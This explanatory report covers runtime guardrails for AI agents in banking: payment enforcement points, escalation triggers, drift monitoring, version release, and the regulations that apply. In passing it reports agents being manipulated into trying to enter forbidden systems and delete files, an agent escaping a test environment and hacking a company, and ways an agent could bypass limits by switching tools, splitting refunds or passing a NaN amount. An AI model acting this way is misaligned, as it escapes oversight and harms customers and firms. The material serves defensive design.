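# Runtime guardrails for AI agents in regulated finance: blocking, escalation, drift detection and champion/challenger release

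## What the controls do, shown on a bank's payments agent

An AI agent uses a language model to plan steps and acts through software tools, whereas a chatbot only produces text. A bank's agent can look up an account, send a payment or close a complaint. Runtime guardrails are checks that a firm runs on an agent while it handles real cases. They sit outside the agent's own reasoning and can change what happens to an input, an output or an action. For example, a guardrail can let a payment through, stop it, or hold it until a member of staff decides. Banks, insurers and brokers can add two slower controls: measuring whether the agent's behaviour changes over weeks, and comparing a new version with the current one before replacing it. Finance needs these controls more than most industries because a sent payment is hard to recover and the firm remains answerable for it, whatever software sent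 it.

### One refund request

Take an invented retail bank whose agent handles refunds and transfers. A customer writes in the bank's app that a furniture shop charged her twice for the same £2,000 sofa, and she asks for the second payment back. The bank's practice is to refund the customer at once and recover the money from the shop afterwards. The case then runs like this:

1. The agent receives the message, together with the customer's identity, which the app has already confirmed.
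2. The language model processes the message and its standing instructions and produces a plan: find the two charges, see whether the shop has already returned one of them, read the refund policy, pay, tell the customer.
3. The agent requests the recent payments on the account from the bank's ledger. The ledger returns two charges of £2,000, four minutes apart.
4. It searches for a refund from the shop and finds none.
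5. It fetches the refund policy, which covers duplicate charges.
6. It requests a payment of £2,000 to the customer's account.
7. It sends the customer a message that the money is on its way.

Steps 3 to 7 are tool calls, each a single request from the agent to outside software. The model produces only text. When part of that text is in a fixed format, ordinary software recognises it as a request, runs it and adds the answer to the text from which the model produces its next step. The agent can therefore depart from the plan in step 2. If the ledger had returned only one charge, the agent would probably have gone on differently, or should have. The trace is the complete ordered record of what the agent did, with the state of the case after each step.

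### Where the controls act

The model can only request a payment, so the bank can put its own software between the request and the payment system. This software is an enforcement point if every payment has to pass through it. An agent that can also reach the payment system another way, such as through an old batch-upload tool, can bypass it.

In the sofa case, the guardrail at the enforcement point receives the request from step 6 and compares it with the bank's written limits. Usually it allows the payment. If the receiving account is on the bank's list of accounts that fraudsters use, the guardrail blocks the payment, so it never runs. If someone changed the customer's payout details the evening before, a sensible bank would have the guardrail escalate the payment, which then waits until an authorised person reviews the case and decides.

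Checks on single payments are poor at catching slow changes. Suppose that over six weeks, the share of cases in which the agent skips step 4, the search for a refund from the shop, rises from 1% to 6%. Each of these refunds passes the checks because it has a real customer, a real charge and a permitted amount. Most are still correct, since most shops have not yet paid the customer back, but the bank now pays some customers who already have their money. This is drift, a change over time in the agent's behaviour, inputs or results, measured against a stated baseline (here the 1%). Staff can find it only by counting skipped searches across many traces. The bank responds with containment, reducing the agent's permissions in stages. It might lower the largest payment the agent can request, then take away the payment tool so that the agent only drafts refunds, and finally shut the agent down.

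The bank will also want to change the agent on purpose. An agent version is the exact combination of model, instructions, tools, reference data, settings and guardrails that is running, so changing the model or rewording an instruction makes a new version. The approved version now in use is the champion, and a candidate to replace it is the challenger. In shadow mode, the challenger receives the same sofa request as the champion, but its request for £2,000 is only logged. If the logged actions look good, the bank can move to a limited live test, in which the challenger acts on a small, capped share of real cases.

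Challengers sometimes fail to beat the existing model. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for trading and expected it to outperform the one in use. In testing it did not do so consistently, and the bank postponed it and kept the old model. This was a trading model rather than an agent, but the logic of the comparison is the same.

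If a new version goes wrong after release, the bank can roll back to the previous one, but this does not recover money the new version has already sent. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warns that recovery and rollback can be difficult or impossible for some AI systems. This might happen if a supplier has withdrawn the old model.

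### The size of the problem

In this invented example, a bank's agent proposes 10,000 refunds and transfers a day. About 10 of them should not go out, because a fraudster supplied the account details, the shop has already paid, or the agent misread an amount. Each one that goes out anyway typically costs the bank £2,000. The figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

The base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful before any check, is therefore 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Without checks, the bank loses about £20,000 a day, or £7.3 million over a year in which the agent works every day. That is enough to pay for serious controls, but harmful payments are so rare that false alarms can easily outnumber them. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a check wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a check flags about 100 of the day's 9,990 harmless payments. Even if it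 also catches all 10 harmful ones, roughly ten out of every eleven flags are false alarms.

### Why testing before launch is not enough

A bank would test the agent before giving it access to customers' money, and these tests are useful. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) recounts a case from the final version of the Board's report, published in October, in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. But testing before release is not enough, for three reasons.

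One is that the same request can produce different steps. A language model usually picks each next word by drawing from a set of probabilities, so an agent that searched for the shop's refund in the test may skip the search on an identical request the next day. Long cases make this worse. The Financial Stability Board points out that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. If each step came out right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a case of 200 steps would still contain at least one error about 18% of the time. (Real errors are probably not independent, and many are harmless, so this is only a feel for the scale.)

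Tests can also miss rare faults. Suppose a fault shows up in one case in a thousand, which is the base rate of harmful payments in the example. A test on 1,000 past cases has a 37% chance of not containing the fault, and the bank needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of meeting it. These figures assume that live cases look like the test cases, and fraudsters work to make sure they don't. The Board says some of agents' erroneous actions may appear only once the agent is live. Test material is also scarce. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams that run or pilot agents, 15 of which evaluated their agents without a fixed set of test tasks and expected answers. Interviewees said that regulated fields lack public data, so teams have to pay experts to write the cases, which took some teams months.

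The remaining reason is that the agent can change after the test without anyone at the bank touching it. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models from outside suppliers, and according to the Financial Stability Board, suppliers may replace the model underneath a product without adequate notice. The bank is then running a version of the agent that it never tested or approved. Even a better model can make the agent worse. Pan and colleagues found that instructions and tests become tailored to how one particular model behaves, and that a newer model can break the agent's workflow. One team kept old models running alongside the new ones for this reason.

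JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, takes a similar view. Its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Board in July 2026, argues that testing before deployment may not be enough for the more capable or riskier agents, because some of an agent's behaviour takes shape only when it runs. It suggests that firms consider authorising actions when the agent attempts them. A bank has its own reasons to prefer flexible controls to a fixed list of required tests, but this argument is easier to believe because it calls for more work by the bank.

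### How far finance has gone by late 2026

Surveys suggest that about half the industry uses agents in some form. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of industry respondents were adopting agentic AI, with 29% running pilots and 23% in wider use. A month later, PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) put the share of banks with pilots at 51%. The 52% figure includes wider use, while the 51% figure covers only pilots, so the comparable figures are 29% of financial firms and 51% of banks. Some of the gap may come from differences in what people call an agent. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise readers to be sceptical of adoption claims because the industry has no clear definition and no agreed way to measure the return.

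The best-documented example is a fraud agent at a large international bank, which the Financial Stability Board presents as a case study. The agent runs continuously, assesses suspicious patterns and proposes new rules for detecting fraud. It has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The Board partly credits it for fraud losses falling by more than a fifth in the first half of financial year 2026, compared with a year earlier. The bank will have changed other things too, so the agent's share of the fall is unclear. The agent has a large influence on which payments the bank stops, but it cannot stop one by itself because human analysts approve every rule before it takes effect.

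Press reports from the autumn show agents moving into routine service work. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that BNY and DBS use agents with limited autonomy in the back office. In its example, a fund manager in Hong Kong emails BNY in the middle of the New York night about a transfer that has not settled, and an agent can read the email and pull the records. Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Anthropic's model Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). That volume is well above the invented payments agent's, but handling an email need not involve moving money. In early December, the Canadian bank BMO was promoting agents for servicing cards, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026).

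Banks are most visibly cautious about payments, at least with other people's agents. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that within a single week in October, several large American banks said an outside agent working for a customer may see the accounts but may not move money on its own. It is less clear what banks allow their own agents to do. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes agents as increasingly embedded in payment workflows at major banks, but an agent can be part of a payment workflow without having the power to pay. The Financial Stability Board, writing about AI of every kind, found banks moving fast in operations and risk management and more cautiously in core front-office decisions. JPMorgan Chase says that banks are "moving deliberately", that the controls it is building now are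 meant for more advanced agents in the future, and that many practices for governing agents are still nascent. An agent that proposes 10,000 payments a day, most of which go out without human involvement, is therefore probably somewhat ahead of what most banks run today.

*Measuring Agents in Production* gives the closest view of how deployed agents work. Besides the 20 interviews, Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and kept the 86 whose systems were in production or in a pilot. Finance and banking was among the most common fields, at 44% of the 69 systems whose builders named one (a system could count in several). Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than 5. By that measure, the seven steps in the sofa case are ordinary, but paying without a person is unusual.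 These figures don't conflict with the Board's hundreds of steps, which describe what an agent can do rather than what firms let it do.

Human evaluation was also the most common way to check output. Of 31 respondents, 74% relied on it, with experts, operators or users judging whether the output was right, while 52% used a second language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so the figures are a better guide to how common human checking is than to how much weight it carries. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and the data stop in November 2025. Models have become much more capable since then, so the typical number of steps has probably gone up.

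Human checking at that level is impractical for the payments agent. At two minutes a payment, reviewing all 10,000 would take 333 hours a day, or about 44 full-time reviewers, to find one bad payment in a thousand. The Financial Stability Board also considers it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as use grows. A bank at this volume needs software to handle most payments and flag the few that a person should see.

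## Find out which rules apply to the agent

Most of the binding rules that apply to the payments agent predate AI agents. They cover payments, the treatment of customers and computer failures, and they apply whether a clerk, a script or a language model sends the money. They rarely specify how a bank should block a payment, hold it for human review, monitor the agent or release a new version. The documents that discuss agents are mostly guidance or voluntary practice. The most detailed binding rules on these controls cover automated trading, which a payments agent does not do.

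The consequences for a bank that departs from a document depend on the document's legal force. Regulators can fine a bank for breaking binding law. Supervisory guidance explains how a regulator reads the law or what it considers good practice. A regulator usually cannot punish a bank just for departing from guidance, though its examiners can ask for the reason. There is no penalty for departing from voluntary practices, but supervisors may borrow from them later.

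### United States: agents fall outside the model guidance

From 2011 until April 2026, American banks managed their models largely under one guidance document, SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as a credit score. Before a bank used a model, people independent of its developers were to check it, and they needed enough authority to get it changed. After launch, the bank was to monitor the model and compare its estimates with actual outcomes. When a model was revised, SR 11-7 recommended something close to a champion/challenger comparison, in which the bank tested the old and new versions against the same real outcomes. A revision that did no better probably needed more work before it replaced the original.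 SR 11-7 contained much less about stopping a single action, since a credit model only produces a number and a person or another system acts on it.

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text is SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance still covers testing, validation, monitoring, governance and suppliers' products, but excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

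Oddly, the exclusion leaves only some of the payments agent's own controls in scope. The new definition covers complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, but not deterministic software that follows fixed rules. On a plain reading, a statistical model that gives each payment a fraud score is in scope, while a fixed cap on payment size, the agent itself and a second language model that reviews its payments are not. A large American bank therefore has guidance on validating the fraud score but none on validating the agent that proposes the payments.

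Even for models in scope, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. The OCC tells banks that non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not, which gives an examiner more room to criticize a bank that has both poor validation and actual losses. The agencies issued the guidance jointly, so the difference may be accidental, but a cautious bank would plan for the FDIC's version.

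In April the agencies also planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk, with particular attention to banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request, which is a set of questions to the industry, may lead to guidance later, but would not by itself bring agents into scope or create a duty.

The gap arguably leaves banks without a standard. A bank cannot look up how much testing an agent needs, and an examiner has no agreed text to compare the bank's testing with. This also hurts careful banks, because when a payment goes wrong they cannot show that they followed a standard.

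However, leaving agents out of the guidance does not exempt them from the law. Federal law lets the agencies act against "unsafe or unsound" practices, and their safety and soundness standards call for internal controls suited to the size and risk of a bank's activities. Neither contains an exception for agents. This is the better reading of the law, but it gives a bank little help in deciding how large a payment an agent may send on its own. Nobody has spelled out which controls are sufficient, so an examiner may end up judging them after the losses. The sensible response is probably to keep using the 2011 practices for agents voluntarily (independent checks, monitoring and comparison with real outcomes) and to write down the reasons for each limit.

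### The Financial Stability Board's voluntary practices

The Financial Stability Board's 12 sound practices fill part of the gap, but they are not binding. When the FSB (2026) opened its consultation in June, it called them a "menu", but in the press release it "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a banking trade body, asked that neither the practices nor the case studies become prescriptive requirements. The practices remained voluntary in the final report of 15 October, as DIGIT notes, and the case studies, including the fraud agent whose rules analysts approve, are illustrations.

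Four of the practices cover the whole firm and eight cover the life of an AI system. Several apply to runtime controls. Firms should keep assessing an application's risks after launch, test and monitor it regularly, and match human oversight to its risk, complexity and autonomy. They should also manage their dependence on suppliers, including the effect on the business if a supplier fails them. None of the 12 headings is about blocking an action or approving a new version, so a bank has to work out how to handle both from the headings on oversight, security and performance.

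The final text is stricter about agents than the June draft. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a new recommendation that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, with more intensive oversight in higher-risk uses. In the sofa case, a change of payout details the evening before would be such a trigger. A guardrail at the enforcement point can apply the trigger whatever the agent plans to do. The bank should not rely on the agent to notice the trigger and ask for approval, because an agent that misreads the case may not ask.

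The Board also removed a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The comparison usefully suggests that each agent should have its own identity, limited permissions and a manager, but it could also lead a bank to rely on common sense that the agent may lack. A clerk who is told to clear the refund backlog by Friday knows to search for the shop's refund anyway. The final report warns instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Reuters links the wider concern among policymakers to incidents such as one in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

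### United Kingdom: old duties, new examples

The invented bank works in pounds, so British rules matter most to it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, has no separate rulebook for AI. Its binding Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, and the senior managers regime, also binding, makes named executives answerable for their areas. Payments law usually requires a bank to refund payments made without the customer's authority. Sanctions law forbids payments to listed people, which makes it the closest of these rules to a direct legal order to block particular payments.

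On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), guidance on how such duties apply to AI. It gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the FCA's supervision, its contacts with industry and its AI Lab, which helps firms test AI systems. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. For the payments agent, the bank has to decide whether a message from a distressed or confused customer should go to a person, which executive owns the payment limits, and how refunds continue if staff switch the agent off. Latham & Watkins expects more supervisory scrutiny and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples and have their evidence ready. The FCA last changed the guidance page on 1 December, so a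 bank should note which version it worked from.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), dated 24 November, sets out expectations specifically for agents. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they built the system or bought it. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. A monthly count of wrong refunds would not meet that last expectation on its own. The FCA also intends to assess agentic services continuously, including how they change over time, which gives a bank another reason to keep records of drift.

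Some of these expectations concern customers' own agents. The woman with the sofa might send her agent to claim the refund. The bank would need to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what she has consented to and what the agent may do. Firms should consider whether to accept payment instructions from agents at all, and what liability they take on if they do. On 30 November, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

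Critics doubt that examples are enough. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argued on 18 November that the October paper sheds little light on what the regulator expects. The page on agents, published six days later, answers part of his complaint, but Albu's summary of it contains no thresholds, such as the payment size at which a person must be involved. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published by the UK government, supports technology-neutral rules over new regimes for AI and describes the main problem as making existing support accessible, consistent and practical. Both Rundle and the plan find that firms struggle to apply general rules to a particular system. General rules age better than detailed ones in a field that changes this fast, but they leave the bank to set its own thresholds, and it may learn that these were wrong only after customers have lost money.

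More rules may follow. The FCA's board commissioned *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance, and the FCA is working the review's recommendations into its current work, according to LawFuel.

### European Union: the AI Act and DORA

If the bank also served customers in the EU, two further laws would matter. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In finance these include systems meant to assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from the credit category.

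An agent that only handles refunds and transfers is therefore not high-risk under these headings. But the classification depends on what the system is for, so a new tool can change it. If the bank let the same agent decide which customers qualify for an overdraft, the credit duties would apply.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that people can override its output or stop it. The firm using the system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, suspend it if it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them under financial law. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that the system complies with the Act. The Act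 does not require a limit check before every action.

The original 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties. An amendment that Parliament and Council negotiators agreed in May 2026 moves the date to 2 December 2027. The separate duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system applies whether or not the system is high-risk, so it would matter for the agent's messages to customers.

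The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) would affect the payments agent more. It has applied since January 2025 and covers the computer systems of EU financial firms, whatever technology they use. Firms must have ways to detect anomalous activity promptly. They must also record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems in a controlled way. Rewording a language model's instructions can alter which payments go out, so a bank would be wise to treat every new agent version as a system change, although DORA does not mention such instructions. The bank cannot do this if a supplier replaces its model without notice, which is a reason to require notice in the contract.

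DORA also requires firms to report major incidents to their supervisor. For banks and payment firms, this duty extends to unplanned events that harm payment services or payment data, whether or not a computer fault caused them. It could therefore cover a wrong payment.

Suppose a new version of the agent misreads amounts and sends 60 wrong payments of €2,000 each over two days. The €120,000 loss exceeds the €100,000 threshold for a major incident, and the incident also exceeds the 24-hour threshold for duration. Meeting two thresholds is enough when an incident affects a critical service, and authorised payment services count as critical. The bank must normally send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month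 of the intermediate one.

The ten or so bad payments on an ordinary day would usually have separate causes, so they would not count as one incident. Smaller incidents that share an apparent root cause can count together if they recur within six months. A slow drift in the agent could therefore become reportable, and the bank will notice only if it groups bad payments by cause.

### Automated trading: the most detailed binding rules

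Trading firms gave software the power to commit money long before language models could use tools, and regulators responded by requiring specific controls. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010, which applies to brokers with access to an exchange or similar trading venue. The broker's controls must reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, its price or size is out of range, or it appears to be a duplicate. With narrow exceptions, the broker must manage these controls directly and exclusively. It must also review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule does not expressly require a kill switch or a gradual release of new software, though the SEC enforced it against Knight Capital after a faulty software release.

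EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 is more specific. It applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Its main requirements match the controls in this field closely:

- Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages must block or cancel orders before they reach the market. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
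- If the firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, the risk function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. This is only for exceptional circumstances.
- Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event.
- The firm must test algorithms away from live markets, and a person whom senior management has designated must review material changes. It must release an algorithm with preset caps on the instruments it trades, its orders, its positions and the venues it uses.
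- A kill function must be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately.

The kill function cannot reverse trades that have already happened.

Whether these rules cover an AI agent depends on what it does, not on whether it uses a language model. Under EU law, trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm decides details such as whether to place an order, when, at what price or in what quantity, with little or no human involvement. This covers an agent that decides to buy 5,000 shares and sends the order, but not one that writes a research note for a human trader who then sets every detail of the order. The American rule depends more on how the order reaches the market. Any order that goes through the broker's market access must pass the controls, whoever or whatever produced it. Neither regime covers the payments agent, because a refund is not an order in a financial instrument.

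Even for trading agents, the limits test only the order, not the reasoning behind it. An agent that misreads a company's results and buys the wrong share can pass every pre-trade check if the price is normal and the quantity is permitted.

### The rules applied to the payments agent

The table assumes a British retail bank that may also operate in the EU or the United States.

| Rule | Force | Does it cover the payments agent? | What it means for the controls |
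|---|---|---|---|
| UK Consumer Duty and senior managers regime | Binding | Yes | Prevent foreseeable harm; named executives answer for the agent |
| UK payments and sanctions law | Binding | Yes | Restore unauthorised payments; block payments to listed people |
| FCA papers of October and November 2026 | Guidance | Yes | Show that controls work in real time; keep evidence |
| FSB sound practices | Voluntary | Yes | Set triggers for human approval; monitor after launch |
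| US model guidance of April 2026 | Guidance | No, but a statistical fraud score may be in scope | General safety and soundness duties still apply to US operations |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding, from December 2027 | No, unless the agent also assesses credit | Check the classification whenever the agent gets a new tool |
| DORA | Binding | Yes, in EU operations | Test and approve each new version; report major incidents |
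| SEC Rule 15c3-5 and EU Regulation 2017/589 | Binding | No | Optional model for payment limits, shutdown and capped release |

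## Write the limits and enforce them before each action

The rules leave payment limits to the bank, so it has to write its own in a form that software can apply before each payment runs.

### Sorting actions into three groups

The bank can start by listing every action the agent's tools make possible and deciding whether each one runs without approval, waits for approval or never runs. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from Santander's AI lab, defines these groups precisely. It takes all the actions an agent could technically perform and removes those that policy forbids. Only some of the remaining actions run without approval, depending on the agent's role and the situation, and the rest go to a person. Nobody can approve a forbidden action, whereas the EU trading rules allow an override. This strictness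 makes sense for a few actions, such as paying someone on a sanctions list, because it prevents a tired or deceived manager from approving them by mistake.

Amount is the easiest feature to turn into a rule. Reversibility is harder because it depends on where the money goes. The bank can often take back a mistaken credit to an account it holds, while a transfer to another bank may be unrecoverable within minutes. Customer impact covers harm that the amount doesn't show. For example, wrongly refusing a £200 refund can matter more to someone with an empty account than £2,000 does to someone with savings. Access means the systems and data that a tool lets the agent use. An agent that can change a customer's payout details controls where every later refund goes, even though the change itself moves no money.

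For the invented bank, the result might look like this:

| Action | Main reason | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read the account or the refund policy | Changes nothing | Runs alone |
| Refund of up to £2,500 to the customer's verified account | Modest amount, often recoverable | Runs alone |
| Refund of more than £2,500 | Amount | Waits for approval |
| Any refund within 48 hours of a change of payout details | Someone may have taken over the account | Waits for approval |
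| Transfer to a payee the customer has never paid | Hard to reverse | Waits for approval |
| Change of payout details | Redirects later refunds | Never runs; staff handle it separately |
| Payment to an account on the fraud or sanctions list | Probable fraud or a breach of the law | Never runs |
| Change to the agent's own limits | Would undo the other rows | Never runs |

A £2,500 limit allows the sofa refund, but it also allows the typical harmful payment of £2,000. Lowering the limit to £1,000 would send more harmful payments to staff for review, along with the sofa refund and every other correct refund of that size. An amount limit mainly caps the cost of a single mistake, so other checks have to find the harmful payments below it.

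The bank should define each row by its effect, not by tool name. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives the example of a support agent whose refunds need approval above a threshold. The agent could produce the same result by issuing several smaller credits or changing what the customer is entitled to. Tallam therefore attaches the approval to the power to hand over value, whichever tool the agent uses. This stops the agent from avoiding approval by switching tools. It prevents the agent from splitting a large refund into smaller ones only if every payout needs approval, so a bank that allows small refunds without approval also needs a running total for each customer.

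Raising a limit should be harder than lowering it. In the Santander proposal, an agent never gains authority automatically for a good record. Any increase needs documented human approval, a time limit and a way to reverse it, whereas a violation can cut the agent's authority at once.

### The Agency-Risk Index, and what it leaves out

A bank with hundreds of agents may also want to rank them by a single score, to decide which to watch most closely. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a score, the Agency-Risk Index, as part of a wider framework for controlling agents at runtime. The researchers did the work in Barclays' model risk management team, though the views are their own.

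The index has three dimensions. Autonomy is how much the agent does independently, adaptability is how far it changes its behaviour in response to feedback, and continuity is how much it carries over from one session to the next. Each dimension has four criteria, scored from 0 to 3, so each can reach 12 points. The index divides each total by 12 and averages the three results:

index = (autonomy/12 + adaptability/12 + continuity/12) / 3

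The payments agent might score 6 for autonomy: 2 points for plans of four or more steps that can branch, 1 for adjusting its goals only within preset bounds, 1 for using its tools in a preset order, and 2 for deciding alone within set limits and escalating exceptions. It might score 3 for adaptability, since it hardly learns from results, and 4 for continuity, since it keeps track of a case but remembers little beyond it. Dividing each score by 12 and averaging the results gives an index of (0.50 + 0.25 + 0.33) / 3, or 0.36. The tiers end at 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, so the agent falls in the second, which the framework calls semi-agentic. Agents in higher tiers get more frequent monitoring and more of the framework's controls.

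An agent that drafts replies to complaints and files them can score the same 13 points out of 36 as the payments agent if it plans in branching steps, uses its tools in a preset order and decides alone within set limits. No criterion measures how much money an agent can move or whether anyone can undo its actions. Raising the payments agent's limit from £2,500 to £250,000 would therefore leave its index at 0.36, while letting it remember customers between sessions would increase the index.

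Averaging also puts a fully autonomous agent in only the second tier if it scores zero on the other two dimensions. With the full 12 points for autonomy, it gets 0.33, slightly less than the payments agent, even though it could set its own goals and act without any approval.

The rest of the framework does take money into account. Wang and colleagues include an example table that scores possible losses and the difficulty of recovery from 1 to 3. The table helps decide how far to restrict an agent after signs of trouble, but it doesn't feed into the index. The index can also detect behavior that a payment limit misses. In one of their examples, a support agent starts rewriting the refund policy during customer chats, and its index rises to 0.71, in the third tier.

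Their test covered the whole framework, using 1,033 scenarios written by a language model. The framework detected 99.8% of violations on average and blocked about 58% of attempts before they were complete. The researchers did not test whether the index puts agents in the right tier.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues at Santander cite the index as a reason to avoid scores in which a low value in one place offsets a high value in another. They propose keeping four features as hard limits regardless of the rest of the profile: access to payments, impact on regulated customers, exposure to security threats, and the right to take irreversible actions. A bank might object that most of its important agents have at least one of these features, so the hard limits would put nearly all of them in the strictest group and no longer rank them. That is a fair reason to keep a score for dividing up monitoring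 effort, but the score should not decide which payments need approval, because a £250,000 payment to the wrong account loses the same amount whether or not the agent has a memory. The researchers have not tried their limits on live agents, but this part of the argument depends more on how losses work than on any trial.

### From request to decision

Once the bank has sorted the actions, the enforcement point applies the result to each request. For the sofa refund, it works like this:

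1. The agent's model produces a request in a fixed format: the refund tool, £2,000, the receiving account, and the charge to refund.
2. The enforcement point reads the fields. If one is missing or unreadable, it refuses the request.
3. It looks up the relevant facts in the bank's own records, including who is logged in, how large the charge was, which accounts the bank has verified for this customer, and when the payout details last changed.
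4. Fixed rules test identity (is this the approved agent, working for this customer?), authority (may it make refunds at all?), amount and payee.
5. The refund runs, waits for a person or stops there, and the enforcement point records the decision.

The rules are deterministic, so the same request and the same facts always produce the same decision.

Common software for building agents leaves out most of step 4 unless the developer adds it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use. By default, none checks before running a tool whether the requested amount or account is allowed. They may check that an account number has the right format, but that does not prevent a payment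 to a fraudster's account.

Three rules for refunds could look like this:

```
For each refund request:

  Rule 1: payee
    if the account is on the fraud or sanctions list      -> REFUSE
    if the account is not verified for this customer      -> REFUSE

  Rule 2: amount
    unless the amount is a number above zero
      and no larger than the original charge              -> REFUSE
    if the amount is more than £2,500                      -> HOLD

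  Rule 3: recent change
    if payout details changed in the last 48 hours        -> HOLD

  If any rule gives REFUSE or cannot finish: do not pay.
  Otherwise, if any rule gives HOLD: wait for a person.
  Otherwise: pay.
```

The sofa refund passes all three rules. If someone changed the payout details the evening before, rule 3 holds it. If the agent misreads the charge and requests £20,000, rule 2 blocks it. A refund that the shop has already paid passes every rule, and catching it requires rules that cover several steps. A refund on a stolen account with old payout details also passes, and detecting that requires checks that return a score.

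Rule 2 allows an amount only if it is an ordinary number within the range, and this wording matters. An early version of ScopeGate, a rule checker built by Mellafe Zuvic, instead refused an amount if it was greater than the limit. Computers have a special value meaning "not a number", and any greater-than comparison with it is false, so a request with that value as its amount got through. The corrected version works the same way as rule 2.

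The corrected ScopeGate refused all 48 hand-made tricks in a test set, such as lookalike characters in account names, and allowed all 10 legitimate requests. An attacking language model that received the reason for each refusal and could try again made 29 forbidden requests in 40 rounds, and none succeeded. These numbers are small. If each attempt had a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding, all 29 would still fail about 23% of the time.

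The same refund request can pass twice even when the rules are correct. ScopeGate requires an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeated request, and the bank's other software, not the model, has to supply it. *ToolFence* (2026) counts how often the agent has used each permission and refuses further calls when the count reaches a maximum. With a maximum of one refund per charge, it would refuse a second £2,000 refund for the sofa. *TraceGrant* (2026) keeps a similar count over a long task, along with the evidence that justifies each action.

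### Why the check sits outside the model, on every path

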